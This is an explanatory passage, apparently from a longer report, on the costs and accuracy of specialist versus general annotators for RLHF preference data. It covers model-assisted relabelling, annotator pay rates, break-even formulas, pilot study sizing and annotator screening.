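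Human checking at this level of detail is expensive. Niwa and colleagues paid about $7.50 per claim for three annotators, and the average answer contained 11.3 claims, so checking one answer cost about $85. A developer might pay that for a few hundred reference labels but would be unlikely to pay it for tens of thousands of training pairs.

### Using models to find doubtful labels

Developers can also keep their human labels and use models to decide which ones to recheck. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) ran four language models, each with four versions of the instructions, and averaged the probabilities they gave each label for every item. If the models favoured a different label from the human one, two experts relabelled the item without seeing either label, then discussed any disagreement. Both experts were co-authors of the paper and knew the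 task well.

The researchers tried this on 640 items from four public datasets, in which people had labelled whether a sentence or summary was consistent with a supplied text. In one item, the text described Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, and the sentence to check was "She is the nominee in 2016." The experts corrected the original label from "inconsistent" to "consistent".

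On average, the models disagreed with 28% of the human labels, and the experts found that 13% of all the labels were wrong. The models were therefore wrong in more than half of these disagreements, but the experts found the errors by rechecking only about a quarter of the data. When the models were more than 95% confident, over two-thirds of the labels they disagreed with were wrong. The experts relabelled only the items on which the models disagreed with the original label, so they may have missed other errors.

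For training data, Nahum and colleagues tried doing without the human recheck. Removing or reversing the labels that the models most confidently disputed improved a small classifier's performance by up to 4%, while doing the same to random labels did not help. They also estimate that labelling with models costs 100 to 1,000 times less than labelling with people. The crowd workers they hired for comparison rarely agreed beyond chance (κ = 0.07), but they had deliberately chosen workers with minimal qualifications and acknowledge that trained ones might do better.

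All four datasets test whether a text supports a claim, not whether the claim is true, because each item included the text needed for the answer. With specialist facts, this method can fail in two ways. A general rater may accept the false claim that only long-term ibuprofen use can harm the kidneys, and if the models also rate it as true, they will not flag the label. Or a pharmacist may correctly reject the claim while the models rate it as true with high confidence. The models will then flag a correct label, and a reviewer who knows less than the pharmacist may overturn it. Whoever rechecks a specialist's label should know the subject at least as well as the specialist.

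### Specialist categories and missing warnings

Models' labels often differ from specialists' labels. *Are Expert-Level Language Models Expert-Level Annotators?* (Tseng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gave models the written guidelines for six labelling tasks in finance, biomedicine and law, and compared their labels with those of human experts. GPT-4o did best, matching 67.8% of the expert labels on average. It matched 82% when identifying types of contract clause, but only 44% when deciding what purpose a passage served in a legal decision. Prompting it to reason step by step or review its own work raised the average to at most 69.6%. A discussion among three models generally did no better than the best of them alone.

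Tseng and colleagues treat the third of labels on which models and experts disagreed as the gap between them. This is too harsh on the models because it assumes that every expert label is right, and a second expert would not have matched all of them either. GPT-4o is also an old model by now, and none of the six tasks involved checking whether a chatbot's answer was true. Still, on these figures, a developer who sent every disputed label back to a specialist would pay for a third of the work twice.

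More recent models have weakened the case for specialists mainly on claims that someone can write down and check against a source. An answer that omits a warning may contain no false claim to check. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can find such gaps in answers to patients' questions. GPT-5 Mini and two open 70-billion-parameter models, one trained further on biomedical text, each scored answers for completeness under several sets of instructions.

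On HealthBench, a large set of medical conversations, the best combination of model and instructions scored a complete answer above an incomplete one 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On MedExpert, a smaller set about pregnancy and young people's mental health, the best figure was 56%. The biomedical training did not help. Showing the models worked examples made them flag more answers but did not make them better at telling complete answers from incomplete ones.

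DeLucia and colleagues also asked whether the scores could reduce the number of answers clinicians had to read. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would have had to review 90% to 92% of all the answers, which is no better than picking answers at random.

MedExpert provides stronger evidence than HealthBench because its labels came directly from clinicians, who marked the omissions and how much harm each could do. On HealthBench, clinicians wrote the criteria for a good answer, but GPT-4.1 decided which answers met them, and the researchers counted an answer as complete if it met three-quarters of them. The models did worse on MedExpert. However, clinicians can differ about what an answer should include, so even a very good judge would not match one clinician's list exactly. The study also didn't include the strongest models available, which may do better.

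When the models wrongly called an answer incomplete, they had usually flagged a minor gap. When they wrongly called one complete, they had often missed the omission altogether. When a model and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched only 24.6% of the time. In one case about pregnancy, the clinician wanted a warning against lifting weights that could fall on the abdomen. The model instead flagged the lack of advice on when to seek help and of any mention of conditions such as pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. A developer who compared only the verdicts would have counted this as agreement, and a chatbot corrected on the model's advice would still have left out the warning about weights.

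## What it costs to require more expertise than the task needs

A developer who worries about missed warnings could hire specialists for every label, but on many judgements a specialist's label costs several times as much as a general rater's and is hardly better. Requiring qualifications that don't improve the labels is called over-specification. To recognise it, a developer has to compare how much more specialists cost with how much more often they are right.

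### What annotators earned in 2026

Many of the published pay figures come from Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits professionals to train AI models and has worked for OpenAI and Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Mercor's average rate was $86 an hour. Al Bayan, an Emirati newspaper, later reported about $105, and *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, an article in the Swedish publication Dagens PS, reported $111. In late November 2026, Mercor gave its average contracted rate as $90. The average depends on which specialists clients are hiring, so these changes don't necessarily mean that pay for the same work rose and then fell.

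AI trainers as a whole earn much less. Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary*, a guide for job seekers, uses listings on job sites to put their average at $31 an hour in early 2026. It gives a range of $12 to $25 for "generalist RLHF rating", which it lists among tasks that anyone could do, so even a company that sells expertise accepts that some preference labelling doesn't require it. The $31 average includes specialists, so using it as the price of a general rater makes specialists look cheaper by comparison than they probably are.

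Mercor's chief executive announced $750 million of new funding in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) and wrote that demand for specialised knowledge "compounds" as models improve. He may be right, but Mercor profits when developers decide that they need experts, so he would have reason to write this even if he were wrong. Clients also pay more than the wage. Sacra, which researches private companies for investors, estimates that contractors receive 60–70% of Mercor's gross revenue, so an hour that earns a specialist $90 would cost the client roughly $130 to $150.

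Rates in individual adverts vary far more than the averages. The highest in the table come from Al Bayan and from PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

| Work | Pay per hour | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Generalist RLHF rating | $12–25 | Mercor |
| General tasks such as reviewing AI search results | About $50 | Al Bayan |
| Law (Mercor's adverts) | $60–150 | Dagens PS |
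| Medicine (Mercor's adverts) | $110–250 | Dagens PS |
| Civil rights law | $400 | PYMNTS |
| Venture capital (partners) | Up to $1,000 | Al Bayan |

The choice of supplier can affect cost as much as the required qualification does. *The AI Training Rate Card*, published by the job board AITraining.jobs, compares adverts from the four weeks to 4 December 2026. Among jobs open to US residents, the best-paying platform typically advertised 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one for the same kind of work. In law, medicine and finance, the median was $300 at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. The categories are broad enough to put a surgeon and a recent law graduate together, so the gap partly reflects seniority. A developer comparing quotes still needs to ask which of the more expensive annotators' skills the task requires.

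Some "expert" jobs don't require knowledge of any particular subject. Mercor advertises for an *Expert Model Trainer* at $50 to $140 an hour, and people can apply "regardless of your industry or expertise" if they can analyse complex information and write well. A developer would look for the same skills in a good general rater. Scale AI, another supplier, advertises a pool of over 700,000 people with degrees, according to beSpacific. A client who wants advice about ibuprofen checked can't tell from that number how many of them are pharmacists.

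*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a professional who ended up doing general rating. Katya, a pseudonym, had worked as a journalist, gone to graduate school and moved into marketing before Mercor hired her. On her first project she wrote model answers and detailed criteria for judging them, which took hours per task and drew on her experience. Mercor cancelled it within days. On the next project she assessed whether chatbots followed instructions and used a suitable tone, often in conversations with people who seemed to be practising English in Malaysia or Vietnam. She could no doubt do this well, but so could many people without her career, and someone who teaches English to beginners might have judged the tone better.

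### How scarce specialists are

Foody told Fast Company that AI developers wanted three to four times as many experts as Mercor could supply, according to Dagens PS. Bianet, a Turkish news site, reports that Mercor claims to accept only 1–2% of applicants. It also found Reddit users with doctorates who couldn't get a contract. Both reports can be true if Mercor has enough applicants with degrees but too few who pass its interviews or know a particular subject.

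Bianet also spoke to a communications expert whose project apparently had more workers than it needed, despite a shortage across the market. The project tripled its workforce while she was on it, and her work fell from twenty hours a week to three hours in total over her last two weeks.

xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, shows how hard it can be to turn a preference for specialists into labels. Perfil's *xAI frena la contratación de especialistas para entrenar a Grok*, based on a Bloomberg report, describes how the company dismissed AI tutors in autumn 2025, many of them generalists, and then looked for more specialists. In 2026 it recruited accountants, finance experts, scientists and even comedians. By June it had paused this hiring, at least partly because its human resources department was overloaded and often couldn't process candidates.

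xAI's change of direction shows only that one company wanted, at the time, a chatbot that was better at subjects such as tax and finance. It doesn't show that general raters are obsolete, though people sometimes cite it as evidence of that. Perfil doesn't compare the labels from before and after the change, and xAI may still need general raters for other work.

### A break-even price

Suppose several raters vote on which of two answers is right, and each correct vote counts as +1 and each wrong one as −1. A rater who is right with probability $p$ adds $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ on average, so one who guesses at random adds 0 and one who is always right adds 1.

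With $n$ independent raters of the same accuracy, the expected total is $n(2p-1)$. The random scatter around that total grows more slowly, roughly as $\sqrt{n}$. The ratio of signal to scatter is therefore about $\sqrt{n}\,(2p-1)$, and to keep it constant with less accurate raters, the developer has to increase $n$ in proportion to $1/(2p-1)^2$. If a specialist is right with probability $p_s$ and a general rater with probability $p_g$, one specialist label is worth about

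$$\left(\frac{2p_s - 1}{2p_g - 1}\right)^2$$

general labels. If specialists cost more than this many times as much as general raters, the developer gets more information from general raters for the same money.

Karger, Oh and Shah (2011), in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, give the squared term a firmer basis. They studied yes-or-no tasks on which workers differ in reliability and asked how many answers a buyer needs per task to keep the error rate below a target $\varepsilon$. Their measure of a crowd's quality is $q$, the average of $(2p-1)^2$ over its members. They prove that the number of answers needed grows in proportion to

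$$\frac{1}{q}\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

when the buyer weights each worker's answers by her estimated reliability. Halving $q$ doubles the cost. Halving the permitted error is cheaper, because it adds only a fixed number of answers each time.

The proof holds up to a constant factor and for the least favourable mix of workers, so it supports the general shape of the break-even formula but not an exact price. The formula also understates the value of a very accurate specialist because it assumes that all raters' votes vary equally, when accurate raters' votes vary less.

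### Two worked cases

In the first case, we assume that general raters judge helpfulness as informed users would 73% of the time, and specialists 77%. In the second, we assume that general raters label specialist facts correctly 55% of the time, and specialists 85%. No study measured all four accuracies on a single task. The 55% is close to the 54% calculated from what members of the public accepted in Shekar and colleagues' medical study, and we deliberately set the 77% only slightly above the 73%.

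One specialist label is worth $(0.54/0.46)^2 \approx 1.4$ general labels on helpfulness and $(0.70/0.10)^2 = 49$ on specialist facts. At Mercor's averages of $90 for specialists and $31 for general raters, a specialist costs about 2.9 times as much. Specialists are therefore worth the extra cost for labeling specialist facts, but not for labeling helpfulness.

A developer can also ask three general raters to label each pair and take the majority choice. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are, which has the probability

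$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

This gives 82% on helpfulness, better than the one specialist's 77%. On specialist facts it gives only 57%, far below her 85%.

Labeling 10,000 pairs of answers once each, at six minutes a label, takes 1,000 hours. Six minutes is between the three to five minutes a pair that students took to check votes on Chatbot Arena and the roughly ten that WebGPT's contractors took. At that pace, one general rater per pair costs $31,000 in wages and three cost $93,000. One specialist per pair costs $90,000 at the November average or $111,000 at the average that Dagens PS reported. Three general raters therefore cost about as much as one specialist, so the choice between them depends almost entirely on who is more often right.

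The next table starts from one general rater per pair and shows what the developer gets for spending more.

| Change | Extra cost | Cost per wrong label avoided: helpfulness | Cost per wrong label avoided: specialist facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add two more general raters | $62,000 | About $70 | About $250 |
| Use one specialist instead | $59,000 | About $150 | About $20 |

Switching to specialists removes only 400 of the 2,700 wrong labels on helpfulness, while adding two general raters removes about 900. On specialist facts, switching removes 3,000 of the 4,500 wrong labels, while adding the general raters removes fewer than 250.

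The second result depends heavily on how accurate the general raters are. This table uses the break-even formula with the specialist's accuracy fixed at 85% and the general rater's pay fixed at $31.

| General raters are right | Break-even pay for a specialist, per hour |
|---|---|
| 55% of the time | $1,520 |
| 60% | $380 |
| 65% | $170 |
| 70% | $95 |
| 75% | $60 |

If general raters are right 55% of the time, even the $1,000 an hour offered to venture capital partners would be below the break-even price, provided the partners were right 85% of the time on the subject. If better instructions and more time raised general raters' accuracy to 75%, a specialist at $90 an hour would no longer be worth hiring. A developer who guesses general raters' accuracy can therefore be badly wrong about whether to hire specialists, and testing it on a few hundred items costs little by comparison. Every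 price in the table would also fall by about 40% if general raters were paid $18.50 an hour, the middle of Mercor's range for generalist rating.

Six minutes is also too short for some specialist work. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* describes a project that paid at least 300 people $100 an hour to answer specialist questions, each of which took about two hours. One question asked for a comparison of laboratory methods for finding genetic variants that affect how genes are switched on. At that pace, 10,000 answers would cost $2 million. Judging such an answer takes less time than writing one, but a specialist will still need more than six minutes to check several claims in a long answer.

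### When extra votes don't help

Matching one specialist who is right 85% of the time would take a majority vote of more than 100 independent general raters who are each right 55% of the time. The break-even formula gives 49 because it ignores that accurate votes vary less. In practice, even 100 would probably not be enough, since both figures assume that raters make mistakes independently and that every claim is equally hard.

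Suppose instead that half the claims are easy and half are misleading. General raters judge 90% of the easy claims correctly and 20% of the misleading ones, so they are still right 55% of the time overall. A majority of three gets 97% of the easy claims right but only 10% of the misleading ones, an average of 54%, so the developer pays three times as much for slightly worse labels. A very large panel would get almost all the easy claims right and almost all the misleading ones wrong, for an average near 50%.

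More votes make the majority answer less accurate on any claim that raters judge correctly less than half the time. The break-even formula doesn't show this because squaring removes the minus sign, so a rater who is right 45% of the time gets the same value as one who is right 55% of the time. Karger and colleagues therefore have to assume that the crowd is right more often than wrong on average. Without that assumption, a crowd that was always wrong would have a perfect $q$ of 1.

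Shared opinions also limit the value of a panel when raters do better than chance. If every two raters' errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the average of $n$ votes is about as informative as

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent votes. With a correlation of 0.3, three raters are worth about two independent ones, and 100 are worth little more than three. General raters' shared trust in an assertive tone could easily produce such a correlation. Specialists have shared blind spots too, particularly if they trained in the same place, so hiring three pharmacists doesn't necessarily give three independent checks.

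Differences between raters can help the developer. In an experiment by Karger and colleagues, 28 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged which of two colours was more like a third. The crowd's estimated quality, $q$, was about 0.175. A crowd would have the same $q$ if every worker was right 71% of the time, or if 17.5% of the workers never made a mistake and the rest guessed.

These two crowds call for different spending. If general raters who average 55% on specialist facts consist of one person in ten who knows the subject perfectly and nine who guess, their $q$ is 0.1, and a specialist's label is worth about five of theirs instead of 49. A simple majority vote is still right only 57% of the time, because it gives the guessers' votes the same weight as everyone else's. To do better, the developer has to find out who the knowledgeable person is. Karger and colleagues do this by giving each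 worker a batch of tasks and giving more weight to workers whose answers tend to agree with other people's. That works when the other raters guess at random, but if most of them believe the same false claim, the method would penalise the one who knows better.

Paying more for the same work is unlikely to solve the problem. Karger and colleagues cite research by Mason and Watts in which higher pay on crowdsourcing platforms brought faster answers but not better ones. Mason and Watts suggest that people who are offered more also think their work is worth more, so they feel no better rewarded. Higher pay may still help keep good raters on a long project, which short experiments can't show. But a developer who wants raters to look up every claim has to ask them to do so and give them time for it.

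### Costs beyond wages

Specialists usually have other jobs, so their labels arrive slowly. El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más "escuchado" por Milei* describes a hospital doctor who works 50 to 60 hours a week and spends about ten more on Mercor's projects on her days off. At ten hours a week, the 1,000 hours in the worked cases would take 20 such doctors five weeks. Finding specialists also takes time. Kim (2026), in *Mercor*, a research report for investors, estimates that traditional recruiters need months. Mercor is faster. A social worker in El Cronista's article started two weeks after her interview, and Katya had 45 minutes between signing the contract for her second project and the induction call.

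Delay matters in RLHF because the model keeps changing. Annotators compare answers from the current version, and labels that arrive two months later may correct mistakes the newer version no longer makes. Al Bayan reports that a speech and language consultant at Mercor found the model needed her expertise less within a few weeks because it learned so quickly from her corrections. That is one person's impression, but if it is common, a developer may need a particular kind of specialist for only a short time. A permanent requirement for specialists would then keep costing money after the model had learned what they could teach it.

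Higher pay also means fewer labels for the same budget. In the helpfulness case, $90,000 buys 10,000 specialist labels or about 29,000 general ones. By the break-even formula, the general labels contain about twice as much information in total. The developer could also use them to label 29,000 different pairs once each, instead of collecting several votes per pair, which would train the reward model on a wider range of questions. Individual mistakes would then partly average out during training, as they seem to have done for Anthropic's crowd workers.

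Requiring specialists usually means fewer annotators as well as fewer labels, so each person's habits affect more of the training data. If 20 doctors split 10,000 labels evenly, each supplies 500, or 5% of the data. One doctor may dislike bullet points, for example, or expect every answer to begin with a diagnosis. If 100 general raters split the same number of labels, each would supply only 1%. OpenAI's reward model was slightly better at predicting the preferences of the contractors who had trained it than those of other contractors, which suggests that models learn some of these habits.

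The people who get specialist work may also resemble one another. Some projects accept only residents of countries such as the US, the UK or Australia, according to Mercor's guide. Bianet reports that the AI interviewers on such platforms count hesitations and words per minute, and treat pace and enunciation as signs of logical thinking. An experienced nurse who speaks slowly or has a strong accent might do badly in the interview, even if she could judge better than most doctors whether a patient would understand an answer.

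Specialists may also replace users' tastes with their own. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports that Mercor offers poets up to $150 an hour to improve models' sense of poetic structure, nuance and emotion. In Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, Foody and the economist Tyler Cowen discuss whether models should learn the aesthetic standards of past eras or current ones. Either way, the developer chooses a standard for everyone who asks the chatbot for a poem. A poet may rightly mark a rhyme as forced, but someone who wants four cheerful lines for her aunt's birthday may like it. If the product is for users like her, the developer has paid up to $150 an hour for a less useful label than she could have given.

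These drawbacks are hardest to justify for the judgements where specialists add least. It is worth waiting for a pharmacist to check the facts in an answer about ibuprofen and ramipril, and a small group of pharmacists is enough if they know those facts. But the developer gains nothing by waiting five weeks for a pharmacist's opinion of the answer's tone.

### The cost of asking for too little

Hiring people who know too little can cost more than requiring too much expertise, but the expense is harder to see. In the specialist-facts case, three general raters per pair cost $93,000 and get about 4,250 of the 10,000 labels wrong. One specialist per pair costs about the same and gets 1,500 wrong. If the developer notices the errors later and has specialists redo the work, the total is $183,000, and the training on the first labels is wasted too.

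Requiring too much expertise shows up in the budget before labelling starts, but requiring too little can produce wrong labels that the developer may not notice. General raters who all miss the same error will agree with one another, and a reward model trained on their choices will predict new choices by similar raters well. The developer would take both results as good signs until a specialist looked at the answers or a user came to harm.

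Consistent labeling errors do more damage than the same number of random ones, because training doesn't average them out. If raters consistently accept confident claims that short-term ibuprofen is safe with any blood pressure medicine, the reward model will learn to score such claims highly, and the language model will make them more often. Paying the same raters for more labels would reinforce the error.

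How much to spend therefore depends on how much a wrong label harms users, as well as on who is right more often. In the worked case, avoiding one wrong label on specialist facts costs about $20. The developer of a chatbot that answers questions about the history of football might reasonably decide that preventing some errors is not worth $20 each. For a chatbot that advises millions of people about their medicines, $20 is a small price for a correct label, and it would still be small if specialists cost three times as much.

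## Testing and screening annotators before hiring at scale

The worked cases used assumed accuracies for general raters and specialists. A developer can measure these accuracies by running a pilot, in which small groups of candidates label a few hundred items before anyone signs a large contract.

### Running the pilot

Test items should come from real user prompts. Of the prompts Ouyang and colleagues collected for InstructGPT, 45.6% asked for a piece of writing and only 15% for the answer to a question, so a pilot built from exam questions would have tested the wrong skill. But a random sample may contain hardly any questions about medicines, so it is better to draw a fixed number of items from each subject and level of difficulty, then weight the results by how common each kind is among user prompts.

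*Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (Hartmann, 2026) shows how much annotators' measured accuracy can depend on how the test items are weighted. Annotators read Reddit comments and decided whether "they" meant several people, an unspecified person or one particular person. On a sample with similar numbers of each, a group of selected annotators was right 78.5% of the time. Their estimated accuracy rose to 92.3% when the results were weighted by how often each use occurs on Reddit, because plural uses are by far the most common. A developer needs both figures, since errors on the rare items may be the ones that harm somebody.

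Hartmann left out comments that remained ambiguous even in context. A pilot should include ambiguous items, because without them annotators will look more accurate than they will be on real work.

Three groups then label the same items: general raters at normal speed, general raters with a search engine and plenty of time, and specialists. The developer should assign general raters to the first two groups at random, so that any difference between those groups comes from the extra time and searching. Each group needs several people, because testing one general rater against one pharmacist compares only those two individuals.

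Every rater answers one question at a time. For the painkiller answers, a rater might first judge whether the claim about long-term use is true, then, in a separate round, judge which answer is easier to follow. Raters should also be able to say that they can't judge an item. OpenAI generally told its contractors to skip items that needed expertise they lacked. This is sensible, but a pilot has to count the skips, because otherwise a rater who skips the hard items will seem more accurate than one who attempts them.

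A panel of specialists from outside the group under test sets the reference labels for factual questions. Each specialist should label alone and name a source before the panel discusses disagreements. The intended users set the reference labels for helpfulness, after reading a short note on any consequences of each answer that aren't obvious. OpenAI's contractors had to infer what a prompt's writer wanted, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the contractors may sometimes have been wrong. If users split evenly over a pair of answers, the pair has no correct label, and the developer should leave it out of the accuracy figures.

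The developer then compares the groups on each question separately, because an overall average could hide a large gap on facts when the gap on tone is small.

| Result on one question | Decision |
|---|---|
| General raters at normal speed do about as well as specialists | Hire general raters |
| General raters catch up only with time and a search engine | Hire general raters and pay for slower work |
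| Specialists stay well ahead | Hire specialists for this question |
| Specialists do badly too | Rewrite the question, or look for a different specialty |

### How many items a pilot needs

Luck can make one group look better than another. By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist (5% significance) and want at least an 80% chance of detecting one that does (80% power). If each group labels its own separate set of items, the number of items per group is about

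$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{p_g(1-p_g) + p_s(1-p_s)}{(p_s - p_g)^2}$$

where $p_g$ and $p_s$ are the accuracies of general raters and specialists. The 1.96 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%. Because the gap is squared, halving it quadruples the number of items.

With the accuracies assumed in the worked cases, a screening test needs about 33 items per group (7.85 × 0.375 / 0.09) to distinguish 55% accuracy from 85% on specialist facts. To distinguish 73% from 77% on helpfulness, it needs about 1,800 items per group.

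A pilot that is too small will probably miss a real difference, and if it does find one, it will probably exaggerate it. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) explains both problems for language research in general. With 100 helpfulness items per group, the pilot would detect the 4-point gap only about 10% of the time. The observed gap would have to be at least 12 points, three times its true size, to count as significant.

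Having both groups label the same items prevents either from getting an easier set by chance and halves the number of reference labels the panel has to produce. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), a paper on testing language models, recommends such paired comparisons because they add precision without requiring more resources.

The usual test for paired data is McNemar's, which ignores every item that both groups got right or both got wrong. Suppose 730 helpfulness items include 69 that only the specialists judged correctly and 40 that only the general raters did. The test statistic is

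$$\frac{(69-40)^2}{69+40} \approx 7.7$$

which is above 3.84, the threshold for 5% significance. So 730 items are enough if exactly one of the groups is right on 15% of them. If that happens on only 10%, about 480 are enough. If the two groups' mistakes are unrelated, the pilot still needs about 1,800.

These numbers assume that the items are independent. Five claims from one answer about ibuprofen are not, because a rater who misunderstands the answer may get all five wrong. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, analyzes related items as a group, because treating them as independent makes the results look more certain than they are. It also corrects for multiple comparisons. A pilot that compares three groups on six questions involves 18 comparisons, and at 5% significance about one will look like a real difference by chance.

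### When no difference appears

If a pilot shows no significant difference between groups of annotators, one group may still be better by an amount the pilot couldn't detect. To draw a useful conclusion, the developer has to decide before the pilot how large a gap would change the hiring decision.

At $90 an hour for specialists and $31 for general raters, specialists are the better choice for helpfulness under the break-even formula only if they are right at least 89% of the time, compared with general raters' 73%. The developer therefore only needs to know whether the gap could be as large as 16 points, not whether it is 4 or zero. If the gap is really 4 points, a pilot with about 200 items per group, far fewer than 1,800, has an 80% chance of producing a 95% confidence interval that lies entirely below 16. At six minutes an item, the labels would cost about $620 for general raters and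 $1,800 for specialists, plus the cost of the reference labels.

A non-inferiority test checks whether one group's performance is at most a set margin worse than another's. Hartmann used one, with a margin of two percentage points, to check whether a language model did as well as people on the hardest uses of "they". For questions about medicines, the margin should be narrower than one based on wages alone, because the harm from a wrong label exceeds the wages spent producing it.

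### Checking the instructions first

Frequent disagreement among raters in the pilot can come from the items or the task as well as the people, so hiring better-qualified raters may not fix it. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, lists unclear task formulation as one cause of inconsistent labels. Specialists will also have to guess what an unclear question means.

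Most disagreements over preferences don't seem to concern facts. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two public preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which at least three people had judged each pair of answers. They read samples of the disagreements and recorded the likely causes, sometimes several for one pair.

| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
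|---|---|---|
| How long or detailed the answer is | 38% | 44% |
| Headings, lists and other layout | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with more than one reasonable meaning | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

In one pair, both answers addressed whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, but one was 356 words long and the other was 53. A rater would know which to prefer from an instruction about length, but not from any qualification.

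The table probably understates the importance of errors, because an error that every rater missed causes no disagreement.

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested whether task design affects disagreement. They recruited 33 computer science graduate students to label 720 prompts from Anthropic's data, each with two answers. Two students labelled each item, and each student labelled the same material twice, at different times and in a different order. In one round, students scored each answer separately from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both answers together and said which was better, if either, and by how much.

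Overall agreement was similar in the two formats, with a weighted κ of 0.48 for single scores and 0.43 for comparisons. But the students disagreed strongly about largely different items in each format. The overlap between the two sets of disputed items was only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and chance alone would give more than 0.1. So a developer who found an item hard to label in one format would often have had little trouble with it in the other.

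The students weren't very consistent with themselves either. When a student scored two answers separately, her scores implied the same verdict as her direct comparison for 60% of pairs. Two students who both compared the answers directly agreed 59% of the time. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that disagreement depends more on the design of the task than on the items. But no student repeated a task in the same format, so some of the disagreement may be ordinary inconsistency.

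The study also didn't vary the wording of the instructions. The researchers deliberately kept them general, asking the students to judge "quality" without defining it. The results are a good reason to suspect the task before the raters, but they don't show how much clearer instructions would have helped. BeaverTails provides more direct evidence on that. Agreement rose after its researchers replaced their criteria, although the workers also got more training and supervision.

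Raters' comments can reveal problems with the instructions. Hartmann's instructions said that "everyone" and "no one" count as plural, but also that statements applying to all members of a group are generic. Many annotators followed the second rule and were marked wrong. Counting their answers as correct raised the selected annotators' accuracy only from 78.5% to 79.7%, but the comments led to better categories for future work. The language models in the study tended to follow the instructions as written, and their output did not reveal the conflict.

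Adding examples to the instructions may not be enough. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), OpenAI gave the supplier Scale AI written instructions and about 100 comparisons that OpenAI's researchers had labelled. Scale AI's labellers still made the same choice as the researchers for only 46% of summaries, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The researchers also often disagreed with one another, so Scale AI had no clear standard for checking its labellers' work.

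Before raising the required qualifications, a developer can ask raters to explain their choices on the most disputed items, then revise the instructions. The developer can test the revision on new items while half the raters keep using the old version. The test should compare accuracy as well as agreement, because an instruction to choose the shorter answer would raise agreement even if users prefer longer ones.

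### Credentials and tests

Hartmann's study also compares people who claimed relevant expertise with people who didn't. Of the 66 native English speakers recruited through Prolific, 41 had listed "English language" among their skills on the platform and 25 had not. Another seven annotators were local students who had done well in linguistics classes, nearly all non-native speakers. Everyone read a 250-word explanation and labelled 48 comments.

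| Group | People | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers who declared expertise in English language | 41 | 68.5% |
| Crowdworkers who did not | 25 | 69.0% |
| Local students | 7 | 80.8% |

Declaring expertise made almost no difference. Hartmann attributes this to Prolific's category, which doesn't clearly mean linguistics, so people may have ticked it because they speak or write English well. A developer who paid more for that category would have gained almost nothing on this task. We can't conclude much from this about people with linguistics degrees, because Hartmann could not find enough of them on Prolific to recruit separately.

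The students' lead over the crowdworkers is uncertain. Their 336 labels came from only seven people, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.104). Two of the students had taken a course on gender and sexuality in English, which probably helped with "they". If the lead is real, it may reflect how Hartmann chose the students, since someone who had seen their coursework knew more about them than a checkbox on a form could show.

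Scores also varied more between individuals than between groups. One student scored 95.7%, the best result in the study, ahead of every language model. Testing candidates can identify people like this regardless of their credentials.

OpenAI screened annotators for InstructGPT with a test in which candidates ranked answers, flagged sensitive text, and wrote replies to sensitive prompts. Researchers scored the replies from 1 to 7, with a soft cutoff of 6. The test did not cover any specialist subject, so it could not have shown which candidates would catch an error about a drug such as ibuprofen.

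It is unclear how the screening affected the labels. The unscreened contractors agreed with one another 4.7 percentage points more often than the screened ones, and the margins of error (1.3 and 1.5 points) make chance an unlikely explanation. The two groups preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's at about the same rate. But OpenAI had mainly wanted people who would notice harmful content, which was too rare in its prompts for this skill to affect the overall figures. A developer who screens for a rare problem should check the results on items that contain it.

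Even a short test can work well if candidates differ a lot. Suppose it has 20 factual items and a pass mark of 15. Someone who is right 85% of the time has a 93% chance of passing, while someone who is right 55% of the time has a 6% chance. In the earlier example of a crowd in which one person in ten knows the subject perfectly and the other nine guess, about 12 of 100 candidates would pass, including all ten who know the subject. At six minutes an item and $31 an hour, testing all 100 would cost $6,200.

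Much shorter tests are unreliable. Hartmann included four comments per person that annotators could understand only by opening the original Reddit thread, then excluded anyone who did worse than chance on them. With three possible answers, a person who guesses has about a 40% chance of getting at least two right and staying in. Hartmann then kept the more accurate half of those who remained, which left 18 crowdworkers but only two of the seven students. The students' average was higher than the average of the people who stayed, so the filter probably removed some good annotators.

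The selected group's 78.5% accuracy is also somewhat inflated, because Hartmann chose its members partly by the same scores, and some had been lucky on those 48 comments. To estimate how accurate people will be after they pass a screening test, a developer has to test them on new items.

Screening annotators before they start is cheaper than discarding their labels afterwards. Hartmann paid crowdworkers $40.98 per 100 comments but kept fewer than half of those who had declared expertise, which raised the cost to $93.33 per 100 usable labels, compared with $68.75 for students.

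### Monitoring after hiring

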